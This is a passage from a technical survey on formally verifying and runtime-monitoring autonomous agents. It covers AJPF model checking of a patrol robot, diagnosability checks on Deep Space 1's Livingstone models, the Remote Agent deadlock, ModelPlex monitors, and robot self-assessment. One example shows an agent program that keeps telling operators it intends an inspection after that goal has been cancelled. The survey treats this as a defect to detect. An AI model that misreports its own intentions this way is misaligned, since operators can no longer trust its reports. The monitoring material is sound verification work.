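which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Similarly, "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good happens". They argue that no model of the real world is exact, and that a proof about the world therefore depends on assumptions hidden deep in the model, where even its builders may overlook them. The agent's own choices are finite, and AJPF can check all of them.

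Fisher and colleagues say the shift also distinguishes an agent that knowingly chooses something dangerous from one that does so because its beliefs are wrong. They compare this with how people judge human pilots. Safety assessments of aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can check whether an agent will. This is an advantage, but an agent with wrong beliefs can still endanger other aircraft.

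Strictly, □B ¬bad does not fit AJPF's grammar, because B must be followed by an atomic statement and ¬bad is not one. Dennis and colleagues explain the formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which the grammar allows as □¬B bad. But this requirement is weaker, because an agent with no sensors and no beliefs would satisfy it. To express the stronger requirement, a programmer can introduce an atomic statement such as safe, define when the agent may believe it, and check □B safe.

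The 500-foot property has the weaker form. It supports a conclusion about the real distance only if the agent acquires the belief separationUnsafe every time the distance falls below 500 feet. In the team's model this is true by construction, but in a real aircraft it depends on the sensor.

### What a claim about the world needs

Take the bedroom at waypoint 3, where the patrol robot must not stop at night. Engineers give the agent a night round that avoids waypoint 3, and use AJPF to prove that it never orders a move to it:

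□(¬A move(0,3) ∧ ¬A move(1,3) ∧ ¬A move(2,3))

where ∧ means "and". To conclude that the robot never stops in the bedroom, they need two more assumptions:

- Accurate beliefs: whenever the agent believes that the robot is at a waypoint, the robot is there.
- Accurate action descriptions: every move from X to Y that begins at X ends at Y.

Whenever the agent orders a move from X to Y, the guard of its plan requires it to believe that the robot is at X. The first assumption means that the robot really is at X, and the second means that the move ends at Y. AJPF has shown that Y is never 3. So if the robot starts the night outside the bedroom, none of its moves ends there.

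The argument fails if either assumption is dropped. With the obstacle between waypoints 0 and 1, the robot can end up at waypoint 3 although the agent never ordered it to go there. If someone has carried the robot to waypoint 2 while the agent still believes it is at 0, the agent may order move(0,1), and the description of that move does not cover a start from 2. Even with both assumptions, the conclusion covers only where moves end, so the robot might still drive through the bedroom on its way somewhere else.

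Dennis and colleagues use the same kind of argument to show that their search robot finds a trapped person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square of the grid. The researchers then assumed that the person stays in one square, that the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is, and that it believes it sees the person exactly when the two are in the same square. If the robot never believed it saw the person, it would eventually believe it was in the person's square. It would then really be there and would believe it saw the person, which is a contradiction. The robot must therefore believe at some point that it sees the person, and because its sensors are accurate, the person is really there. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for a 3 × 3 grid.

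The great merit of this method is that it states each assumption in a formula, where anyone can question it. The assumption about movement is questionable because, in the plans that Dennis and colleagues print, the robot adds the belief that it is in the new square before it orders the move. That belief is false until the robot arrives, so the agent's own program violates a strict reading of the assumption. This would be easy to fix, for example by having the agent wait for its sensors to confirm its position. Engineers can also use monitors to check such assumptions while a robot is running.

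### Does the agent know what it intends?

Claims about corridors and aircraft need these extra assumptions because they compare something in the program with something outside it. An agent's beliefs about its own intentions are different, because both sides of the comparison are inside the program. Suppose the agent keeps beliefs of the form intends(x), which it uses to tell operators what it is doing. They are correct if

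□(B intends(x) ⇔ I x)

where ⇔ means "exactly when". In words: always, the agent holds the belief intends(x) exactly when x is among its intentions. Because the language has no "for every", an engineer has to write one copy of the formula for each goal x in the program.

Here is a small program that breaks it. The robot can carry out an inspection at waypoint 3, and an operator can cancel the inspection.

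```
1  +!inspect(3) : {B at(0)} ← +intends(inspect(3)), move(0,3), photograph(3),
                              −intends(inspect(3)), +inspect(3);
2  +cancelled(3) : {B intends(inspect(3))} ← −!inspect(3);
```

In an ordinary run, plan 1 records the intention, drives to waypoint 3, takes the photograph and deletes the record. If the operator cancels while the robot is driving, and the agent handles the cancellation as soon as the move ends, plan 2 drops the goal. This also drops the remaining steps of plan 1, including the one that deletes the record.

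| Moment | B intends(inspect(3)) | I inspect(3) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sets out | true | true |
| Plan 2 drops the goal | true | false |
| From then on | true | false |

If asked what it is doing, the robot will answer that it intends to inspect waypoint 3, although it has no intentions left. A test without a cancellation would miss this, but AJPF would find it if the substitute environment can send the cancellation. The fault and its repair are the same as for the Executive's fuel readings. Plan 2 should also delete intends(inspect(3)).

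Even the repaired program might fail the formula as written. The agent counts as intending the inspection as soon as it has chosen plan 1, at stage C, but it adds the belief only at stage D. If AJPF compares the two in between, it will report a mismatch. A more lenient formula allows for the delay:

□◊(B intends(x) ⇔ I x)

This requires that the belief and the intention always come back into agreement. The original program fails this too, since the false belief is permanent if nobody orders another inspection. But an agent that was wrong about itself for an hour every night would still satisfy the lenient formula.

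A better solution is often to keep no second record. Gwendolen plans can test the agent's goals directly in their guards, as one of the Executive's plans does. If the agent answers questions about its goals by looking them up, there is no copy to become outdated. The answer is slightly less precise, because some goals are not yet intentions.

The grammar also limits what engineers can ask about self-knowledge. Because B takes only an atomic statement, B B at(0) ("the agent believes that it believes it is at 0") is not a formula, and neither is B I inspect(3). Fisher and colleagues propose requiring that an agent never intend anything it believes will eventually lead to something bad. This requirement cannot be written in the grammar either, because the belief is about a consequence rather than a single fact.

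The belief intends(inspect(3)) gets round the restriction because it is an atomic statement. To AJPF, though, "intends" is a word like any other, and only the formula connects it with the agent's real intentions. Beliefs about beliefs can work the same way. A programmer can have the agent store believes(at(0)) and check

□(B believes(at(0)) ⇔ B at(0))

A belief about that belief would need another stored statement, believes(believes(at(0))), and another formula to check it.

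## How is a machine's model of its own parts checked before use?

Before a machine relies on a model of its own parts, engineers can check that the model has no contradictions or gaps and that the machine's sensors can reveal the faults the model describes. Neither check shows that the model matches the hardware. NASA developed both checks for Livingstone, a diagnosis program that flew on the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in 1999. Livingstone was part of the Remote Agent, the first artificial intelligence software to control an operational spacecraft. A planner turned the mission's goals into tasks, a program called the Executive issued commands to carry them out, and Livingstone determined which parts of the spacecraft were working.

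### A valve as a set of modes

A Livingstone model divides the spacecraft into components and gives each one a list of modes, some normal and some faulty. In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons describe a valve with four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. Each mode constrains quantities such as the flow, which can be off, low, nominal or high. In the closed mode, the flow must be off. The model also lists the transitions between modes. A closed valve that receives the command "open" moves to the open mode, and any valve can move to a faulty mode at any moment without a command.

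The values are deliberately coarse. Williams and Nayak (1996) argue in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* that a model with coarse values still holds when the engineers' detailed figures are slightly wrong, which avoids false diagnoses. Coarse values also keep the number of states finite, as model checking requires.

Components affect each other through shared values. Williams and Nayak describe a valve driver, a unit that passes commands to a valve. The driver forwards "open" and "close" only when it is on, so a working valve may fail to move because its driver is off.

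### From readings to modes

Livingstone tracks the commands the Executive issues, predicts what the sensors should read, and compares that with the actual readings. If they disagree, it looks for a combination of component modes that fits the readings. Suppose the Executive commands a closed valve to open, but the flow stays off. A working driver and a working valve would have produced a flow, so Livingstone rejects that combination. A stuck valve or a failed driver would fit the reading.

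Livingstone ranks the explanations by probability, using Bayes' rule:

P(τ | O) ∝ P(O | τ) · P(τ)

Here τ is one way the parts may have changed, and O is the set of readings. P(O | τ) is 0 if the change rules out the readings and 1 if it implies them. If valves stick with probability 1 in 1,000 and drivers fail with probability 1 in 10,000, a stuck valve is ten times as likely as a failed driver. Williams and Nayak concede that P(O | τ) is hard to estimate when a change allows the readings without implying them.

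Livingstone's model of a simulated spacecraft had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations, too many to try one by one. When Livingstone rejects a combination, it identifies the part that conflicts with the readings and skips all other combinations that share it. In seven simulated failures, it examined between 4 and 16 combinations and took at most 5.5 seconds. It was usually left with two explanations, because spacecraft carry few sensors to save weight.

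### Looking for contradictions and gaps

In 2000 Pecheur and Simmons presented a program that translates Livingstone models into the input language of SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University, and translates SMV's counterexamples back into the terms of the engineers' own model. SMV checks only the model of the spacecraft, not the Livingstone program itself. Pecheur and Simmons argue that the program hardly changes between applications and that its users can trust it as C programmers trust their compiler.

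Three of the properties they check apply to almost any component:

- Consistency: two transitions out of the same mode never apply at once.
- Completeness: at least one transition always applies.
- Reachability: the component can get into each of its modes.

Suppose someone adds a rule that a closed valve stays closed when the pressure is high. If the command "open" arrives at high pressure, a healthy valve must be both open and closed at the next step. No state satisfies that, so Livingstone would rule out a healthy valve and report a fault. Conversely, if no transition covers a closed valve that receives no command, the model allows the valve to open by itself, and Livingstone could accept a reading that it should report as a fault.

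Engineers can also write properties for a particular machine, such as

AG(¬broken → EF(flow = high))

AG means "always, in every execution", and EF means "eventually, in at least one possible future". The formula requires that, as long as nothing is broken, some series of events leads to a high flow. The operator ◇, as used for the patrol robot, would require a high flow in every future, including those in which nobody opens the valve.

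SMV handles whole sets of states at once by representing them as logical conditions. For example, the condition "flow = off" covers every state in which the flow is off, whatever the other components are doing. This let SMV take under a minute to process a 10⁵⁰-state model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars. Every state was also within three transitions of the start, which helped. These models are very broad and shallow because valves and tanks react to commands but impose little order of their own.

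The Deep Space 1 model was several thousand lines long. SMV found several bugs in it after engineers had tested it extensively by conventional means. Pecheur and Simmons call these bugs minor, so the result is stronger evidence of the method's thoroughness than of its value to that mission.

### Can the sensors reveal the fault?

A model can pass all these checks and still fail to support diagnosis, because some faults don't show up in the readings. A fault is diagnosable if the available observations are always enough to distinguish it from normal operation.

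In *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003) test whether a fault is diagnosable by looking for a "critical pair". This is a pair of executions with the same commands and observations, only one of which ends with the fault. If such a pair exists, no diagnosis program can be certain which execution happened, because it receives identical information in both cases. If none exists, the fault is diagnosable, because a program that lists every state compatible with the commands and observations will never list both a faulty state and a healthy one.

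To find a critical pair, engineers put two copies of the model side by side, give them the same commands and require them to produce the same observations. They then ask the model checker whether any execution satisfies

◇(faulty(copy 1) ∧ healthy(copy 2))

In one example, a valve can stick closed and the only instrument is a flow sensor. We assume that the sensor works and the supply tank is full. Both copies start with the valve closed, and the valve in copy 1 sticks at step 1.

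| Step | Command | Copy 1 (faulty) | Copy 2 (healthy) | Flow readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | closed | closed | off, off |
| 1 | none | stuck closed | closed | off, off |
| 2 | close | stuck closed | closed | off, off |
| 3 | open | stuck closed | open | off, nominal |

The copies form a critical pair at steps 1 and 2. At step 3 their readings differ, and the fault becomes visible. The patrol robot's frozen camera is similar, because it sends the same picture as a working camera would until something moves in front of it.

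The stuck valve is therefore not diagnosable by the strict definition. Cimatti and colleagues consider it unrealistic to demand an exact answer at every moment, and let engineers restrict the search to a context, which limits the starting states and executions considered. In the context "the latest command was to open the valve", a healthy valve always gives a flow and a stuck one never does, so there is no critical pair and the fault is diagnosable. This means operators must command the valve to open before they can trust a report that it works, but opening a fuel valve just to test it may be a bad idea.

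The result also depends on which other faults the model includes. Suppose the flow sensor can fail by always reading "off". After the command "open", a stuck valve with a good sensor gives the same reading as a good valve with a dead sensor. Livingstone can detect that something is wrong, but not which part has failed. A switch that senses the valve's position would distinguish the two cases if only one part has failed. If the valve is open but the flow sensor is dead and the switch wrongly reads "closed", the readings again match those of a stuck valve.

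Cimatti and colleagues tried the method on a Livingstone model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. The model had about 800 variables, and the two copies together still had about 600 after simplification. Checkers that used SMV's original technique found no answer in 24 hours. A checker based on a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, solved each problem in less than two seconds. While refining one of the properties, the researchers noticed odd behaviour and traced it to a statement missing from the model, even though engineers had tested the model repeatedly.

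Diagnosability is closely connected to self-knowledge. In logics of knowledge, an agent knows something if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio (2005) restate diagnosability in these terms in *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems*. At step 2, the machine does not know that its valve has stuck, because a healthy valve would have given it the same readings.

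### Testing the diagnosis program as well

Diagnosability shows that an ideal program could find the fault, but Livingstone might miss it because it limits its search to save time. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, therefore run the real program against a simulated spacecraft. Engineers write a script of possible commands and faults, and Livingstone PathFinder runs every sequence the script allows, returning to saved states to try the alternatives. The simulator receives the commands and the faults, while Livingstone receives only the commands and the resulting readings. PathFinder compares Livingstone's diagnosis with the simulated faults.

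For the X-34 model, one script produced 10,216 states and took over three hours. Lindsey and Pecheur first required at least one of Livingstone's explanations to match the simulated faults exactly. PathFinder reported 9,621 errors, but all except 137 were trivial cases in which the fault had not yet had a visible effect, like the stuck valve before step 3. They then relaxed the test to require only that at least one explanation contain no false fault. That left five errors, all worth investigating. As they acknowledge, the explanation "nothing is wrong" always passes the relaxed test, so a diagnosis program that never reported a fault would produce no errors.

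In one of the five errors, a helium valve stayed open after a command to close. Livingstone diagnosed a fault in the switch that senses the valve's position, or an unknown fault, but never a stuck valve. Specialists corrected this by adjusting the model's fault probabilities, which the consistency and completeness checks do not cover.

An earlier run had exposed a bug in Livingstone itself. When Livingstone returned to a saved state, it did not restore its internal data properly, so its diagnoses were then wrong. The developers fixed this in a new release. PathFinder was unusually likely to trigger the bug because it constantly returns to saved states, but the bug is still a reason not to trust Livingstone as one would trust a compiler.

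### Consistent, but true?

PathFinder normally uses the same model for the simulator and for the diagnosis. This saves work and isolates errors in the diagnosis program, but the test cannot detect a mistake about the hardware because both sides share it. Lindsey and Pecheur call inaccurate models a main source of problems in such applications, and they were studying how to connect an independent simulator. Cimatti and colleagues explicitly leave out the question of whether the model is accurate.

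Suppose a technician has crossed two wires, so that the command "open" closes the valve and "close" opens it. The model still has the commands the right way round. It is consistent and complete, all its modes are reachable, and the two-copy test still shows that a stuck valve is diagnosable once the Executive has commanded it to open. But when the Executive sends "open" to the closed valve, the valve stays closed, there is no flow, and Livingstone reports that a working valve is stuck. An empty tank would lead to the same false report if the model assumes that the tank is always full.

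Properties such as "a high flow is possible" offer a little protection, because they state what an engineer expects of the machine, and a mismatch may show that the model is wrong. But if the engineer's expectation contains the same mistake, only the hardware can reveal it. Operating each valve on a test stand would expose the crossed wires. Testing the faulty modes is harder, because it requires broken parts. The scenarios prepared for Deep Space 1 included a thruster valve stuck closed, but *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) notes that every planned failure was simulated, though it looked real to the Remote Agent. Such a test is useful, but it compares the model with the engineers' idea of a stuck valve, and a real one may behave differently, for example by leaking.

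### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

The one serious failure in flight had a different source. The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as expected (SpaceDaily, 1999). The spacecraft was healthy and parts of the Remote Agent were still running, but the Executive had stopped issuing commands.

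Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain what had happened. Two tasks in the software exchanged signals, and each waited for the other when it had nothing to do. Before waiting, the first task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. The failure needed an unlucky order of events:

1. The first task checks the counter and finds no new signal.
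2. Before it starts to wait, the second task sends a signal.
3. The first task starts to wait, although the signal has already come.
4. The second task waits for a reply, which the first will send only after it wakes up.

Neither task could ever continue, which programmers call a deadlock. The fix is to make the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt. More than 300 hours of system testing on the ground never produced this timing. Checking Livingstone's model would not have helped either, because the error was in the Executive's code.

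Model checking could have found the error that made part of the Executive fail in space. In 1997, before that part was written, Havelund and colleagues checked another part of the Executive with SPIN, a model checker for programs whose tasks run side by side. They found five errors, one of which had exactly the same pattern as the one that later caused the failure. They were evaluating the method, not approving the software for flight, and translating the code into a model by hand took about twelve person-weeks.

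After the failure, the group set out to find the bug over a weekend, without contact with the team that had already diagnosed it. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a small model of those lines in Java and checked it with the original Java PathFinder, which at the time translated Java into SPIN's language. It reported the deadlock. Members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, so they relied heavily on experience to find the bug, and the model checker proved their suspicion right.

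By then the Remote Agent had already completed the remaining 30 per cent of its objectives in a new six-hour scenario on Friday 21 May, with the bug still in its code. The engineers had written a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

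## How does a running system detect that its self-model is wrong?

A running system can detect errors in its self-model by comparing the model's predictions with sensor readings. A monitor can check the assumptions behind a proof in the same way. Either check helps only if the sensors can reveal a mismatch while there is still time to act on it.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, use a cruise-control agent to show how a risky assumption gets into a proof. The agent can receive four perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each may be present or absent, so AJPF has 2⁴ = 16 combinations to try each time the agent checks its surroundings. To shorten the search, engineers might assume that a driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, which removes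 four of the 16. Suppose the system crashes when both pedals are pressed. AJPF never tries that combination, so the proof succeeds even though a real driver could cause the crash.

### One specification, two uses

Ferrando and colleagues write the assumption as a trace expression, which describes the sequences of events that may occur. The events are actions and changes of belief, such as +brakes when the agent learns that the driver has started braking and −brakes when the driver stops braking. They use the same expression to generate both the surroundings that AJPF explores and a monitor for the real car.

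| Notation | Sequences it allows |
|---|---|
| ε | The empty sequence |
| ϑ : τ | An event of type ϑ, then a sequence from τ |
| τ₁ · τ₂ | A sequence from τ₁, then one from τ₂ |
| τ₁ ∨ τ₂ | A sequence from either |
| τ₁ ∧ τ₂ | A sequence that both allow |
| τ₁ \| τ₂ | One sequence from each, interleaved in any order |
| ϑ ≫ τ | Any sequence whose events of type ϑ, taken alone, fit τ |

The assumption about the pedals then takes three lines, if we leave out reports that only repeat what the agent already believes:

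```
Neither      = (+accelerates : Accelerating) ∨ (+brakes : Braking)
Accelerating = (−accelerates : Neither)
Braking      = (−brakes : Neither)
```

The monitor starts with the expression Neither and replaces it after each event. If the current expression does not allow an event, the monitor raises an alarm.

| Event | Accepted trace | Monitor's state | Rejected trace | Monitor's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
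| 1 | +accelerates | Accelerating | +accelerates | Accelerating |
| 2 | −accelerates | Neither | +brakes | Alarm |
| 3 | +brakes | Braking | | |

For model checking, a translator turns the trace expression into Java code that supplies only the combinations the expression allows. Ferrando and colleagues added the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. They then checked that, once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes that it is safe or that it is braking. The two assumptions cut the search from 4,906 states to 1,677, and the time from about half an hour to just over eight minutes. The researchers have yet to prove that the Java code and the trace expression always describe the same surroundings. If the two differed, the monitor would be checking slightly different assumptions from those in the proof.

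The crash with both pedals down is a thought experiment, but the team did produce a crash in a motorway simulator by breaking the other assumption, that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. They changed the agent so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property still held under that assumption, but in the simulator a driver could accelerate in unsafe conditions and crash the car. The monitor logged the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

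Once the driver is accelerating, this rule requires the road to stay safe until the driver lifts off the pedal. If the car in front brakes suddenly, the monitor will raise an alarm before any driver could react. The alarm is correct, since the proof did not cover that situation, but it would occur on most motorway journeys.

### Monitoring what an action does

Many engineers find trace expressions hard to write, so *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds a simpler language that compiles to trace expressions. In this language, an engineer can state that an action causes a belief. Such a statement works like the postcondition in an action description, so the monitor can check part of the agent's self-model directly.

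The team tested this on a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. They assumed, among other things, that ordering the mast to open always leads to the belief that it is open. AJPF ran out of memory without such assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them, after exploring 10,438 states. The researchers then made the mast fail to open. The monitor reported the failure only when the agent ordered its next action, a turn of the wheels, because until then the belief that the mast was open could still have arrived.

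The monitor's computing time added little to the delay. It took about 0.7 milliseconds per event on the rover and 0.5 on the cruise control, however long the system had been running, and it used hardly any extra memory. But the rule contains no deadline. If the patrol robot gets stuck at waypoint 3 after move(0, 1), the agent never orders another action, and a monitor waiting only for at(1) never raises an alarm. Trace expressions have a timing extension that could supply a deadline.

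### When the model includes physics

Trace expressions describe separate events, whereas a car's speed changes continuously. A proof about braking needs a model of the controller together with the physics. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method for deriving monitors from such a model once somebody has proved it safe. The proof has the form

A → [α\*] S

α is one round of the control loop, in which the controller chooses a command and the car then moves for a fraction of a second. The star means the round may repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the starting conditions A hold, the car is in a safe state S after any number of rounds.

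The monitor looks at one round at a time. It takes the measured values before the round, x, and after it, x⁺, and checks

⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺)

The angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run", so the formula is true if the model could have produced the change that the sensors measured. ModelPlex uses proof to derive in advance a simpler condition that a computer can evaluate while the car is driving. For example, if full braking in the model slows the car by at least 5 m/s², part of the condition after t seconds of braking is v⁺ ≤ v − 5t.

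The guarantee for the real car comes from linking the rounds together. If the car starts in A and every round passes the check, the model allows the whole journey, and the proof covers every journey the model allows. The guarantee lasts only as long as the checks succeed, and it depends on accurate measurements. The monitor also detects a deviation only after it has happened, because it cannot measure a movement in advance. Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* therefore treats controller monitors separately from model monitors. A controller monitor can reject a bad command before the car carries it out, but it cannot stop road conditions, such as a wet surface, from making the car move in a way the model does not allow.

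Simplex, a design from the 1990s, used monitors to guard a controller that nobody had verified. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex goes beyond Simplex by deriving the monitors from the verified model, proving them correct, and checking the physics as well as the commands. A programmer could still introduce an error when turning a monitor's formula into software. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a tool that produces controller programs with proofs, including proofs about the computer's arithmetic. Its developers have used this approach to build a safeguard for ground robots that follow waypoints.

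### Ten metres or twelve and a half

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle, and its self-model gives its braking rate as 5 m/s². The formula v²/(2b) gives a stopping distance of 10 metres, so the car starts to brake 10 metres away. But it slows at only 4 m/s² and needs 12.5 metres. If nothing else happens, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

| Time since braking began | Expected speed | True speed | Distance left | Deceleration now needed |
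|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 9.5 m/s | 9.6 m/s | 9.0 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m/s | 8.0 m/s | 5.5 m | 5.8 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 2.0 m | 9.0 m/s² |

The error is easier to detect from the car's speed than from its position. After half a second, the car is moving 0.5 m/s faster than its self-model predicts, but it is only 12.5 centimetres further along. With a perfect speed sensor, a monitor that checks every tenth of a second would raise the alarm at its first check, because the car's speed would be 9.6 m/s instead of the predicted 9.5 m/s.

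This is soon enough only if the car can still brake harder. If the cause is a worn brake, and a second brake can raise the deceleration to 6 m/s², the second brake must take effect within about 0.56 seconds. If the road is wet and the tyres cannot grip any harder, no alarm after the start of braking will let the car stop in time. Testing the brakes gently beforehand might not help either, since a car on a road that allows 4 m/s² will pass a test at 2 m/s². The car has to start braking earlier, so the engineers should have assumed a deceleration of 4 m/s² or less in the proof.

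Sensor noise delays the alarm. Suppose the speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.25 m/s in either direction. To avoid false alarms, the monitor must ignore differences of up to 0.25 m/s. In the worst case the sensor also reads 0.25 m/s too low, so the true difference has to reach 0.5 m/s before the alarm is certain. That takes half a second and leaves 0.06 seconds for the second brake to take effect. With a sensor error of 0.3 m/s, the alarm could come after 0.6 seconds, which is too late. No monitor can remove the delay caused by sensor error, though *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot measure their state exactly.

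### Robots that estimate their own chances

Some robots estimate how likely they are to succeed before they start. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot had to navigate to a goal and could tell a human partner how confident it was. For each version of the task, it ran 100 simulations and recorded the reward from each, counting zero or more as a good result. It then compared how far the rewards rose above zero with how far they fell below. For example, if 80 runs earn 10 points and 20 runs lose 20, the average gain over all 100 runs is 8 and the average loss is 4, so the ratio is 2. The researchers expressed the result on a scale from −1 to 1 and divided the scale into five levels of confidence:

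| Score | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | Very bad |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | Bad |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | Fair |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Good |
| Above 0.75 | Very good |

The simulations can only be as accurate as the model they use. If the car with weak brakes used this method 11 metres from the obstacle, and its model assumed braking at 5 m/s², it would stop in time in all 100 simulations and report very good confidence, and running 10,000 simulations would not change that result.

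In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) therefore have the agent keep checking during the task. A fast statistical test compares the agent's observations with its model's predictions and determines when the agent needs to reassess its chances of success. They tried this on a simulated delivery task. In the braking example, the speed readings would trigger a new assessment, but that assessment would be more accurate only if the agent also corrected the figure of 5 m/s².

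*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2024) describes assumption-alignment tracking, an approach associated with Gautam, Goodrich and colleagues, in which a robot runs yes-or-no checks on whether the assumptions its algorithm needs are true. For the patrol robot, these assumptions might be "the floor is dry" and "the map matches the corridor". Such checks can warn of trouble before the robot's performance suffers. Israelsen and Ahmed object that a sophisticated agent depends on an enormous number of assumptions, and that identifying them all is hard. They propose that the agent also evaluate its own decision-making model. This seems a sensible addition, but it cannot replace the checks, because a model can pass the agent's own evaluation and still be wrong about whether the floor is dry.

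### False alarms

Every statistical monitor has to trade false alarms against missed faults. Suppose the patrol robot normally takes 60 seconds to get from waypoint 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds and a bell-shaped distribution. An alarm set at 70 seconds will go off about 23 times in every 1,000 normal trips, and one set at 75 seconds about once. If a worn motor then adds 8 seconds to each trip, the 70-second alarm detects the fault after three trips on average, and the 75-second alarm after about twelve. The extra false alarms might be worth it for a robot that carries medicine, but operators who get 23 of them may start to ignore the monitor.

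Exact rules produce false alarms too. If a driver moves quickly from the accelerator to the brake, the report +brakes may arrive just before −accelerates, and the monitor will register both pedals as down. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) adds probabilities to the notation, which may suit such cases better than a strict yes-or-no verdict.

Uncertainty also builds up when a proof has many assumptions. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) addresses how to combine separate monitors' confidence. If a proof needs ten assumptions and each monitor gives 95 per cent confidence in its own, the probability that all ten hold is about 60 per cent if the assumptions are independent, but could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent if they are not.

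An alarm can correctly report a broken assumption even when the violation is harmless. Ferrando and colleagues point out that pressing both pedals breaks an assumption but may not cause a crash, and they leave open how to separate dangerous violations from acceptable ones. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) partly answers this question for systems that use a neural network to perceive their surroundings. An algorithm computes the weakest condition on the network's outputs that still guarantees safety, so engineers don't have to guess an assumption. A monitor then checks the outputs against this condition and raises an alarm only when the rest of the system can no longer guarantee safety. The calculation still relies on a model of the rest of the system.

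### Faults that the monitor cannot see

A monitor that reads the agent's beliefs gets the same information as the agent, so it cannot detect that the patrol robot's camera has frozen either. A diagnosability check can show in advance which faults the existing sensors will never reveal.

A monitor also cannot check an assumption that nobody has written down, such as that the floor is dry. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) cites the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using runtime verification in practice. That view fits the examples here, where the monitors take less than a millisecond per event but people have to think of the rules.

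The monitor itself may be faulty. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that most monitoring tools in use have no proof of correctness, and presents one that does. The tool monitors groups of language-model agents for errors in how they use shared data, such as an agent reading a value twice and getting different results because another agent changed it in between. A full proof was possible because the record of completed operations is always enough to determine whether such an error has happened.

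*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses an easier method, comparing two monitors. The researchers recorded 18 simulated medical-evacuation missions and checked rules about what must have happened earlier in the mission. Their monitor found violations at six of 32 points in time, and MonPoly, an independent program, found the same six. This agreement is good evidence that the researchers programmed the rules correctly, but not that they chose the right rules, since both programs checked the same ones. In 65,000 measurements, the checks took microseconds per event, not counting the time the language model needed.

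### After the alarm

When a monitor detects a violation in service, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system, or having the agent reason about whether it is still safe. In the braking example, a driver who takes two seconds to respond would be too late. A car at 10 m/s covers 20 metres in that time if it has not started to brake, and if it is already braking at 4 m/s², it reaches the obstacle in 1.4 seconds.

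An automatic response works better if the monitor identifies what went wrong. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), the monitor takes an action and the robot's sensor values before and after it, and lists every assumption they contradict, as a first step towards recovery. Monitoring can also extend what a robot can do safely. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) reports that a simulated service robot with an assumption monitor kept its safety property in more situations than its original assumptions covered.

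The fallback must also be safe and must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, a vehicle that detects weak brakes should not rely on braking harder. A patrol robot can often stop safely, unless it is in front of a fire exit, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. In a 2021 talk, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher criticised the popular practice of building a system, letting it act freely and relying on a monitor to flag bad behaviour. He recommended verifying the agent's decisions beforehand and combining several kinds of check.

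On the wet floor, the patrol robot can no longer stop within 20 centimetres when travelling at 1 metre per second, but at 0.6 metres per second it can stop in about 18 centimetres. As a fallback, the agent could slow the robot to that speed when a sensor detects water, and engineers could prove in advance that the lower speed is safe as long as the friction coefficient is at least 0.1. However, the robot travels about 33 centimetres while slowing down, and neither this proof nor the earlier one applies until it reaches the lower speed.

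## Can an agent repair its self-model without losing its proofs?

When an action stops doing what the self-model predicts, an agent can correct its description of that action and rewrite the plans that rely on it. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer et al., 2020) proposes using AJPF to verify the rewritten plans before the agent uses them. By 2025 Stringer had built and tested the repair in Gwendolen, but not the verification.

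### When to give up on a description

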